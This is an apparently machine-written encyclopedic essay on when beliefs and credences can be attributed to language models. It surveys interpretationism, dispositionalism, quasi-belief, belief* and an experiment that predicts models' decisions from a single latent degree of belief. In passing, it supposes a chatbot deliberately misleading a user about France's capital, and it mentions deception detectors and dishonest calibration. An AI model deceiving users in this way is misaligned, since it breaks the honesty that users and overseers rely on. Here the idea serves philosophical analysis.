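# Criteria for attributing beliefs to computational systems

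## What it means to attribute a belief to a machine

A belief is a state of taking something to be true. If someone believes that Lyon is the capital of France, the words after "that" express a proposition, which can be true or false. This one is false, so the belief is mistaken. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude because it is one of several stances a thinker can take towards a proposition. People now often attribute beliefs to computer programs, especially chatbots that run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. For example, a user says that the chatbot "thinks" a restaurant is open, or a researcher reports that a model is "80% confident" in its answer. We need to know what such statements mean before we can ask whether they are true.

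The attitude matters as much as the proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares a system that believes a dangerous event such as a war has occurred with one that has the war as its goal. The proposition is much the same, but the people in charge of the system would want to react very differently. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so if the two don't match, the belief is wrong. A desire works the other way round, so a person with an unsatisfied desire tries to change the world. Supposition differs from both because it involves no commitment. Someone looking at a clear sky can suppose that it is raining to work out that the match would be off.

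Storing information is not the same as believing it. An atlas records that Paris is the capital of France, but nobody thinks the atlas believes this. If it has the wrong capital, the mistake belongs to whoever compiled it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes roughly this distinction, holding that carrying information is not enough for belief, which requires an internal state that has truth as its standard of correctness. The paper also sets out a quick argument that language models have beliefs: they can tell you the capital of France, so they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A doubter can easily reply that the model stores the answer as the atlas does, without knowing anything.

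Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are given as numbers from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. Two people can give the same answer to a question with quite different credences. For example, both may say that David Fincher directed Fight Club when one is nearly certain and the other is half guessing. This difference would show if someone offered them a bet.

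### How a language model produces text

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Posttraining then adjusts the weights further, using sample conversations and human rankings of answers, so that the model responds to questions rather than just continuing text.

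*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example input "Who directed Fight Club?" This text is the model's context, which is all the text it receives as input. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, which refine them based on the surrounding tokens. These temporary numbers, called activations, change with every text, while the weights stay fixed. From the final activations, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, in a step called sampling. If it picks "David", it appends "David" to the context and runs the network again, and this time it might pick "Fincher". Another run might produce different tokens. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer. They generate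 this reasoning in the same way, and it becomes part of the context that shapes the answer.

A neural network might hold beliefs in its weights or in its activations. People have standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, which they hold even when they are asleep, and they also sometimes actively judge that something is so. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would encode its standing beliefs and its activations would encode its active ones.

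*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a program cannot believe anything because it only predicts tokens. The paper objects that posttraining optimises the network for things other than prediction, and that the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Both objections are correct, but a network that does more than predict tokens may still have no beliefs.

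### Meaning, existence and evidence

Keeling and Street separate three questions about claims such as "the model is 95% confident that Fincher directed Fight Club." The semantic question is what the claim means, and in particular whether the person making it is literally attributing a degree of belief to the model. The metaphysical question is whether the model has any such state. The epistemic question is whether researchers' methods can detect it.

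If the claim that a model has a certain credence is shorthand for a fact about its output probabilities, it can be true even if the model has no beliefs. If such claims are meant literally and models have no credences, they are all false, however careful the experiments behind them. If models do have credences but the experiments fail to track them, the literal claims will still generally be false. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they have serious doubts about the measurements.

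Keeling and Street take a firmer position on the semantic question, arguing that scientists mean their belief attributions literally. The claims look literal, and researchers back them with measurements by asking the model for a percentage, counting how often it repeats an answer over many runs, or reading off the probability it gives to the token "True". Researchers who take these measurements presumably think there is a fact to find. Since this is only a presumption, Keeling and Street also try the two most obvious ways of reading the claims as shorthand and argue that neither works.

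Researchers attribute confidence to language models in propositions about films, chemistry and much else, not only in propositions about text, such as that "Fincher" comes after "David" in some string. So by "confidence" they can't just mean next-token probability, which depends on the particular string. For example, the probability of "David" after "Who directed Fight Club?" applies only to that string. If a researcher asks for the surname only, the relevant token changes to "Fincher", but the proposition about who directed the film stays the same.

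Or perhaps researchers only want to extract useful numbers. An engineer might train a chatbot to attach percentages to its answers so that users know how far to rely on them. For this purpose, the percentages need to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers marked "80%" are true, but they don't need to reflect anything the model believes. Keeling and Street reply that the people who develop these methods usually say they also want honest models. They cite Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who observed that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person and that this would be compatible with a kind of dishonesty. This worry makes sense only if the model could have its own level of confidence that differs from the percentage it gives.

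"Credence" also has a second established use. In much of economics, a credence is a formal construct. If a person's choices are consistent enough, a theorist can represent that person as maximising expected utility relative to a set of credences, without claiming that anything in the person's head corresponds to them. Keeling and Street deny that researchers on language models have this use in mind. If they did, they would cite consistent choices as evidence, but they cite reports and answer frequencies instead. They also say that confidence gives insight into a model's processing, which a formal construct could not do. Some liken two models that choose the same answer to two exam candidates who tick the same box with different degrees of certainty, which suggests that they mean the same kind of state that people have.

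This is a good argument about the papers that Keeling and Street discuss, but it fits some newer work less well. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask a model many differently framed questions about the same uncertain matter, infer a single number from some of the responses, and use it to predict the others. They call this number a degree of belief and set aside whether belief consists in such predictability. Their usage matches neither of the shorthands that Keeling and Street rule out. It is much closer to the economists' construct, and some of the evidence comes from decisions and bets, which Keeling and Street said such a usage would call for. The literal reading is therefore a reasonable default for research papers, but readers have to check for exceptions.

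Everyday talk is harder to interpret. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats it as make-believe, so that talk about a chatbot's opinions would resemble talk about what a character in a film wants. But many users do not seem to be pretending. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) starts from the observation that many people feel compelled to respond to language models as if the models had inner lives like their own. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, recall the philosopher Daniel Dennett's explanation that humans automatically treat anything that seems to act rationally as having beliefs and desires, because this helps them predict what it will do. That would explain the habit whether or not the attributions are true. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" are philosophically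 loaded and tempt people to see these systems as more human-like than they are.

If claims that a machine has beliefs are meant literally, their truth depends on what a belief is. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) concedes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. According to interpretationism, a system has a belief if treating it as rational, and as having that belief, predicts its behaviour well enough. According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in the ways typical of that belief. According to representationalism, it is to have an internal representation of it that plays the role of belief.

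The choice of theory can settle whether a machine has beliefs before anyone runs an experiment. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs on every viable interpretationist theory and every viable, purely behavioural version of dispositionalism. Representationalism doesn't settle the question as quickly, because it holds that belief depends on what happens inside the system.

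### Quasi-belief and belief*

Much research can proceed without settling this dispute, and philosophers have coined terms for that purpose. The better known is "quasi-belief", which comes from Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-belief that Fincher directed Fight Club if an observer can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it. The long extracts in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, make clear that this is exactly the interpretationist definition of belief. Chalmers, however, stipulates it as the meaning of a new word rather than proposing it as a theory of belief, and he notes that most philosophers reject that theory. An interpretationist will say that every quasi-belief is a belief and a critic will say that it need not be, but they can still agree about which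 quasi-beliefs a model has.

The term "quasi-belief" leaves much open, including whether the system has a mind. Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them, because an observer can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon objects that a term that applies so easily is nearly useless. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have quasi-desires to learn about the person typing, yet it seems to differ in kind from a modern language model. He argues that someone eventually has to say whether a model has real beliefs and desires.

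Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" is useful for stating predictions. If a model quasi-believes that a file is in a certain folder, one can expect it to look there. But Chalmers did not intend the term to be used as evidence that a system has a mind. Used that way, it would support attributing a mind to a robot vacuum cleaner as much as to a chatbot.

In his paper on interpretability, Chalmers also offers the option of using plainer words with fewer connotations: "models" of the world for beliefs, "goals" for desires and "probabilities" for credences. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal, and few people would take that to mean it has a mind.

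Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, proposes "belief*", with an asterisk, and spells out what it takes to have one. A language model has the belief* that Fincher directed Fight Club if it does roughly the following:

- it consistently gives that answer, or something equivalent, when someone asks directly;
- it often draws on the fact when another task makes it relevant, such as listing Fincher's films;
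- it rarely outputs a denial of it, or of its obvious consequences, or text that reads as a confession of ignorance;
- it combines the fact with its other beliefs* to reach straightforward conclusions that matter to what it is writing;
- it keeps all this up until it meets evidence to the contrary.

Schwitzgebel intends the boundaries of belief to be vague. An attribution has to be good enough for the purpose at hand, and people, like machines, are not perfectly consistent.

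Even so, belief* requires more than a single well-formed reply. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then worked out that the atomic number must be 27 but still called the element iron, and finally listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and settled on cobalt. Asked whether waffles are better than eggs, ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes favoured one, sometimes the other, and sometimes would not choose. Schwitzgebel judged that neither model had a belief* about the question it was asked, though he thought that models probably did have one about the capital of France. Both models are now old, and their lapses are weak evidence about current ones. Whether contradictions like those about manganese would also rule out a quasi-belief depends on the scheme of interpretation, and the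 definition of quasi-belief requires only that the scheme be appropriate.

Belief* is defined so that a system can have it whether or not the system is conscious. On Schwitzgebel's own account, full belief involves conscious experience, such as surprise when the thing believed turns out to be false, so a system with no experience would be a borderline believer at best. Belief* also allows any internal machinery that supports the right pattern of behaviour.

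Schwitzgebel doubts that the asterisk will last. Suppose a nursing robot normally fetches a patient's pills from a certain drawer, and someone moves them while it is out of the room. When the robot comes back, it goes to the old drawer, and if it can talk, it may ask whether somebody has moved the pills. Almost anyone would explain this by saying that the robot believed the pills were still there. Schwitzgebel expects people to keep talking this way until this is what "believe" means, and he expects that those who still want to argue about whether the robot is conscious will have to find another word.

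## Predicting behaviour by assuming rationality

People who say the nursing robot believed the pills were in the old drawer also assume that it wanted to fetch them and would act sensibly on its beliefs. Interpretationism turns this everyday way of explaining behaviour into a theory of belief.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you find out what it is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and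 want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would further its goals if its beliefs were true.

By default, you assume that an agent believes the truths that it has had a chance to learn and that matter to its interests. Someone who has spent an hour in a room usually knows who else is there, but not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers. To attribute a false belief, you need to explain how the agent came to hold it, and most of that explanation consists of true beliefs. For example, a man might wrongly believe something because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. You start by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, and you relax this assumption when you have to.

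Dennett claims that something is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. It believes a particular proposition if the most predictive interpretation attributes that belief to it.

An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone and would have no use for beliefs and desires, which may seem to make belief depend on the observer. Dennett replies that the Martians could still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict each movement of his fingers. But countless other finger movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians miss the pattern if they don't see what all these possibilities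 have in common.

Dennett later generalised this idea in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he counts a pattern in data as real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description contains errors. Talk of beliefs and desires would then be true of people because it summarises a huge amount of physical detail and still predicts what they do.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to language models in 2025. Smolin and Wilder quote their formulation, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. On this account, predictive success is enough for belief, and a system has no beliefs that make no difference to how well anyone could predict it.

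Only Goldstein and Lederman's version of the intentional stance is a theory of what belief is. Some researchers use weaker versions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict the model's behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of the stance as at least good evidence that a system is an agent, which leaves room for counterevidence such as inconsistent answers to different users. The forum post *tools agents and sycophantic things* recommends the stance as a practical tool and takes no position on whether the model has a mind.

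### Assigning beliefs and desires together

Many different combinations of belief and desire can make the same act rational. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Lyon is the capital of France. It might believe this and want to tell the truth, or it might believe that the capital is Paris and want to mislead the user or play a character who is bad at geography.

Further behaviour narrows the choice between these explanations. If the user asks for a train ticket to the French capital and the chatbot books one to Paris, it is hard to maintain that the chatbot believed what it said about Lyon. If it books one to Lyon, an honest mistake looks more likely, although a determined deceiver would do the same. The user could then say that the game is over and that they need a correct answer for an exam. If the chatbot still answers "Lyon", the role-playing explanation looks weak too. However, one can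 always save the deception hypothesis by attributing more elaborate desires to the chatbot.

David Lewis proposed constraints to deal with this problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. One constraint is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is that they should be reasonable for someone with his evidence and upbringing. Lewis later stressed the importance of the second constraint, because without it an interpreter could make any behaviour look reasonable by pairing a bizarre desire with a suitably bizarre belief. He also thought that a person's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say.

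For a language model, we would have to use its training in place of a life history like Karl's. The chatbot's training text repeatedly names Paris as the capital, and its posttraining favoured helpful answers, so we would be unlikely to start by assuming that it has a settled wish to deceive people about Lyon. But it is less clear what a language model ought to want than what a person ought to. Dennett's basic list of desires for people includes survival, food and comfort, and none of these obviously applies to a language model.

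Donald Davidson faced the same difficulty with meaning. If a man says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, an interpreter who knows no German can guess that he holds the sentence true. But he holds it true because of what it means and what he believes about the weather, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. This provisionally fixes the speaker's beliefs, so the interpreter can work out what his sentences mean. Davidson thought interpretation requires this assumption, because if an interpretation makes nearly everything a speaker says false, the interpreter has no reason to think it has captured his beliefs at all.

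Davidson was also a holist, meaning he thought the content of each belief depends on many others. In an example he borrowed from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak tree, and people say the dog thinks the cat is up the oak. Davidson doubted this, because believing something about an oak tree seems to require many general beliefs about trees. (He also thought a believer must have the concept of belief, which is a far stronger demand.) Similarly, no single answer could show that a chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France, because the chatbot would also need beliefs about cities, countries and governments.

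In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) makes the same point more formally. He defines a function B(s, p), which is true when the machine in state s counts as believing the sentence p. McCarthy gives standards for judging the whole function rather than one belief at a time. The beliefs should include some of their own obvious consequences, change sensibly with new information and be as consistent as possible. Together with the machine's goals, they should explain as much of its behaviour as possible. If two functions explain the behaviour equally well, the one that attributes fewer beliefs is better. Several good functions may remain, so he says the machine believes p only if all the reasonably good ones attribute p to it.

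He compares this to breaking a code. A very short coded message can have several solutions, but people almost never find two for a long one. The chatbot's remark about Lyon is like a very short message, so more than one interpretation may fit it.

If two interpretations are equally good given all the evidence, Dennett thinks there is no further fact about which is right. He says the same of people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. Such ties could be more common with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

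The assumption of rationality can't be too strict. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that systems that work by predicting the next word are bound to make incoherent probability judgements, so someone could offer them a set of bets on which they would lose money whatever happened. Even if this is right, language models could still have beliefs according to interpretationism. People make incoherent judgements too, and the theory requires only enough rationality for the predictions to work.

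### The thermostat

A common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs to almost anything. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, the intentional stance correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett answers that this prediction is worthless, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. McCarthy's preference for attributing fewer beliefs also rules out such cases, since it leaves stones with none.

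The thermostat is harder to dismiss because it responds to its surroundings. McCarthy attributes exactly three possible beliefs to a simple one: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. Its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy admits he chose the example partly to provoke, and that anyone can understand a thermostat without talking about beliefs. Still, he sees some benefit in attributing them, because thermostats measure temperature in different ways and the same three beliefs describe them all.

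Attributing beliefs to a machine can also help to find a fault. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed it was cold, or whether the one on the furnace was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; the downstairs controller had tried to shut off the hot water and failed because a valve was stuck.

Dennett counts the thermostat as a believer, but at the very bottom of the scale. He first attributes about half a dozen beliefs to it, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but decides that this is too much because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. At most, one can say it believes that some quantity is too high or too low.

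Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat eyes to spot people shivering, ears so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives its internal states more roles as conclusions from some states and premises for others, and makes the device harder to use for any other job. Eventually only one interpretation is workable in practice, and by then Dennett is happy to say that the device has beliefs about the heat in this particular room.

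Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter test, which he calls the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single physiological explanation is likely to cover all of these cases and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it therefore unites facts that would otherwise look unrelated. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism already explains everything its supposed beliefs and desires explain.

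A language model produces all its output by predicting tokens, but this doesn't show that it fails as well. That explanation covers everything the model writes, so it doesn't identify what the model's various uses of the fact that Paris is the capital of France have in common, as a belief would. Whether some narrower mechanism does so depends on the model's internals.

The thermostat therefore shows that predictability alone is a weak criterion for belief. Dennett and Bennett both strengthen it by looking for many kinds of evidence that lead to a belief and many kinds of behaviour that depend on it.

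### Block's look-up table

Ned Block would not accept varied behaviour as a sufficient criterion. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. An observer who treated the machine as a rational agent with beliefs would predict its behaviour as well as a person's. Block thinks the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

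No one could build this machine. If the judge types 500 words in the hour and about ten words would make sense at each point, its table would need about 10<sup>500</sup> entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Dennett argues that his test requires more of a system's internal structure than it appears to, because anything that copes with a complicated and changing environment must have an internal organisation that reflects it. This seems true of every machine that anyone could build.

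Block replies that a theory of what intelligence is has to cover possible machines too, and I don't see how the "if and only if" version of interpretationism can escape this. Its defenders can either insist that the machine really would have beliefs or add a requirement about how the system produces its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* uses the philosopher William Child's terms for these two options. Pure interpretationism makes interpretability sufficient for belief, while supplemented interpretationism also requires some background condition. That condition could be a ban on look-up tables, but anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that prediction is enough.

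A real model's weights can't hold a table like Block's, but they can hold many memorised answers, and "Paris" may well be one of them. It is therefore better to test models with harder questions, and with decisions that depend on the answers in different ways.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) thought the crucial issue was whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They found models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Smolin and Wilder have since measured how much attributing beliefs to newer models helps to predict their behaviour.

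### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave a model 16 differently worded prompts about each question, such as whether a particular patient has kidney disease. If the model has a degree of belief about the patient, that belief should affect all 16 responses, so some of them should be enough to predict the rest.

They call this degree of belief z, a number from 0 to 1. It is a latent variable, so the researchers never observe it directly and have to estimate it from the responses. Each case has one z, which is the only link between the responses.

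This would prove nothing without restrictions, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode any behaviour at all. The main restriction is monotonicity: the higher z is, the more likely the model must be to act as if the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder use the formula

logit Pr(a<sub>j</sub> = 1 | z) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> · logit(z), with β<sub>j</sub> > 0

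Here a<sub>j</sub> = 1 means that the model takes the action, for example by recommending a test. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The researchers estimate α<sub>j</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> from other cases. Together, these two numbers determine the threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not. β<sub>j</sub> alone determines how sharply the model's behaviour changes there. With a threshold of one third and β<sub>j</sub> = 3, the model would act about 11% of the time when z is 0.2 and about 89% of the time when z is 0.5.

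The threshold represents a desire, since a model that strongly wants to avoid missing a sick patient will recommend tests at a low z. The problem of the chatbot and Lyon returns here in mathematical form. If you raise every z and every threshold by the same amount on the logit scale, all the predicted decisions stay the same. Decisions alone therefore can't distinguish a confident but cautious model from a less confident but bolder one. To tell them apart, Smolin and Wilder also ask the model for a numerical probability and assume that its answers scatter around z. In effect, they rely on Lewis's idea that beliefs normally show in what someone says.

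They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, based on records from a US national health survey;
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in the party game Werewolf, where players with secret roles try to work out who is who, based on transcripts of games between language models;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

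Three of the 16 prompts call for an estimate of how likely something is: one as a number, one as a choice between five ranges and one as a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 call for a decision. One is a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 present four decisions in three ways each: as a bet, as a choice between harmful errors and as a rule with a stated threshold.

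In the betting version, the model wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. With a credence of p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). For r = 2, this is one third. In the second version, a missed case is r times as bad as an unnecessary test. Skipping the test has an expected loss of pr and testing has an expected loss of 1 − p, so testing is better above the same credence. In the third version, the model is instructed to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. An agent that cares only about the expected result should make the same decision in all three versions.

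Smolin and Wilder use four values of r. The table shows what such an agent would do with a credence of 0.25.

| Points won (r) | Credence needed to accept | Expected gain at a credence of 0.25 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.25 | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | +0.25 | Accept |
| 9 | 10% | +1.5 | Accept |
| 19 | 5% | +4 | Accept |

Anyone who sees these four decisions can infer that the agent's credence is between 20% and 33.3%, provided that it wants points and doesn't mind risk.

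The researchers tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GLM-5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. In the main test, they hid all 13 decisions for held-out cases, estimated z from the three probability reports and predicted the decisions. They also predicted the reports from the decisions. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which measures how often predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower.

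A harder test was to predict kinds of decision that hadn't been used to fit the formula. For example, the researchers could fit it to error-cost and threshold decisions about patients and werewolves, then predict bets about experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions still ordered the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. They were much worse for weaker models. This is the most impressive result in the paper, because a statistical summary of old responses wouldn't normally carry over to a new type of decision on a new subject.

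Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two latent numbers instead of one and allowing a more flexible relation between z and the decisions. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. For capable models, the decisions contained little information about the true answer beyond what z captured.

Researchers rarely need all 16 prompts. For the best models, the answer to one request for a numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance that the other responses gave together. For weak models, that answer was a much poorer substitute for the others. This supports measuring a capable model's confidence by asking for it, at least if confidence means whatever best predicts the model's decisions.

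The weaker models also treated equivalent decisions differently. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. Smolin and Wilder point out that this might be risk aversion rather than irrationality, so even here a difference in desires could explain an apparent failure of belief. The strongest models showed hardly any such differences, and their thresholds were closest to those in their instructions. Smolin and Wilder think it is useful to describe even weaker models as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not as probabilities.

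### What a sceptic can accept

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A hospital calculator that works out a patient's risk from age and blood pressure and compares it with a threshold the doctor enters would do extremely well on the kidney cases, because one number determines all its decisions. Yet few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. An interpretationist can reply that the language models handled three unrelated subjects and followed instructions in ordinary English, which puts them much further up Dennett's scale. But every task was a one-off decision about a yes-or-no question, so the range of behaviour is still narrow.

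A sceptic can also argue that the model makes a new estimate of the risk each time it reads a patient's record and has no lasting opinion about the patient. Every prompt told the model to give its reasoning before its answer, so it could write down an estimate and then compare it with the threshold in its instructions. Smolin and Wilder find that the more capable models behave more as if they did this. The consistency would then show only that the model's estimates are similar each time it reads the same record. In another experiment, answers that followed the same written reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. This matters for deciding what has the belief.

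There may not even be a single internal state behind the 16 responses. The model might have a separate habit for each kind of prompt, with all of them sensitive to the same facts, such as the patient's age. Its responses would then rise and fall together, and one number would predict them well. Under Goldstein and Lederman's definition, the model would still have a degree of belief, because the definition requires only that the predictions succeed. Someone who thinks a belief is a state inside the system would have to examine the model's internals to find out whether it has one.

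## Stable dispositions across contexts

On a dispositionalist view, a belief is a collection of tendencies, and nothing inside the system has to connect them. A language model with a separate habit for each kind of prompt could therefore still have beliefs.

The idea comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) discusses the belief that ice is dangerously thin. A skater who believes this tells herself and others that the ice is thin, objects when someone denies it and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders and imagines possible disasters. Ryle held that to believe the ice is thin is to be prone to do such things, even when she isn't doing any of them. In the same way, salt in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water.

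### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) developed Ryle's idea into a fuller theory. People associate the belief that there is beer in the fridge with a cluster of dispositions, which he calls its stereotype. Some are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Some are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Others are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer. Having the belief means matching the stereotype closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

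A child revising for a test may remember that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but not be sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Saying that she believes they landed there in 1620 is fair if we want to predict her score in a quiz on dates, but misleading if we want to know whether she would conclude that Europeans landed there, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases.

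The dispositions also hold only if nothing interferes. Joe is stingy, so he may not tell a thirsty guest about his beer, and he certainly won't if speaking would set off a bomb. His silence in either case doesn't count against his believing that the beer is there. But if he says there is no beer, and he isn't lying, under pressure or confused about the question, he probably doesn't believe there is any. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates excused failures to show a disposition from other failures. One sign that a failure is excused is that it happens only in special circumstances.

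A language model can still be credited with a belief when it gives a conflicting answer, if something excuses that answer. Role-play excuses a chatbot's answer that Lyon is the capital of France, provided that the chatbot answers Paris again when the role-play ends. It is hard to see what could excuse a switch to Lyon that happens because the user listed the cities in a different order.

Some people match only part of the stereotype for a belief, and no condition excuses their failure to match the rest. Ellen studied Spanish at school and sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Geraldine denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana and deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter takes drugs, but she is suspicious and afraid when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes.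 Schwitzgebel says that both women are in between believing and not believing. Geraldine is quite confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, so a middling credence, such as 0.6, doesn't describe her. He thinks there is no further fact about what she really believes once we know what she would do, say and feel in all these situations.

An interpretationist would look for the whole set of beliefs and desires that makes the most sense of Geraldine's behaviour, assuming that she is mostly rational. A dispositionalist can take one belief at a time and compare her with its stereotype, however irrational she is about everything else. She still has to be somewhat rational to fit most stereotypes, because they include drawing obvious conclusions. Her desires matter too, since only someone who wants a beer will go to the fridge for one. Schwitzgebel accepts this because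 he isn't trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states. Dispositionalists therefore still have to work out whether a chatbot that says "Lyon" is mistaken or wants to deceive.

### The case for superficialism

Schwitzgebel calls his view "superficialism" because it makes belief depend entirely on surface features, namely how something acts and reacts and, in his version, what it consciously experiences. Interpretationism is also superficialist, and neither theory requires a particular kind of brain or program.

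If an alien recoiled in horror from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thought less of anyone who wore them, most people would say it believed that plaid dungarees are hideous, however different its brain was from ours. They would not say this of a creature that had a brain like ours but none of these reactions.

Schwitzgebel also argues that people care about surface dispositions. Suppose Trina believes that the dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but different internal machinery, so philosophers say that he only "schmelieves" it. People would want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and would use it more than "believe" or "schmelieve", since they rarely know what goes on inside a new acquaintance. The architecture of the human mind is a fact about humans, but a general scientific theory of belief also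 has to cover aliens and machines. Schwitzgebel thinks that ruling out machines simply because they work differently would cut the inquiry short.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, adds that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how the mind is built. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, ten and 127, and it is unclear which of these beliefs the person has stored. In-between cases of belief are also hard for representationalists to explain, because a representation seems to be either present or absent.

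Superficialism is practical for language models because you can test for beliefs without deciphering the weights. Schwitzgebel tried this on GPT-4 in 2023. He concluded that it had no belief* about the element near manganese, as he later did with Claude. But he thought it might have a belief* about the capital of France, because it contradicted him when he suggested Nice and used the correct answer to recommend places to a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital.

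### Do beliefs cause behaviour?

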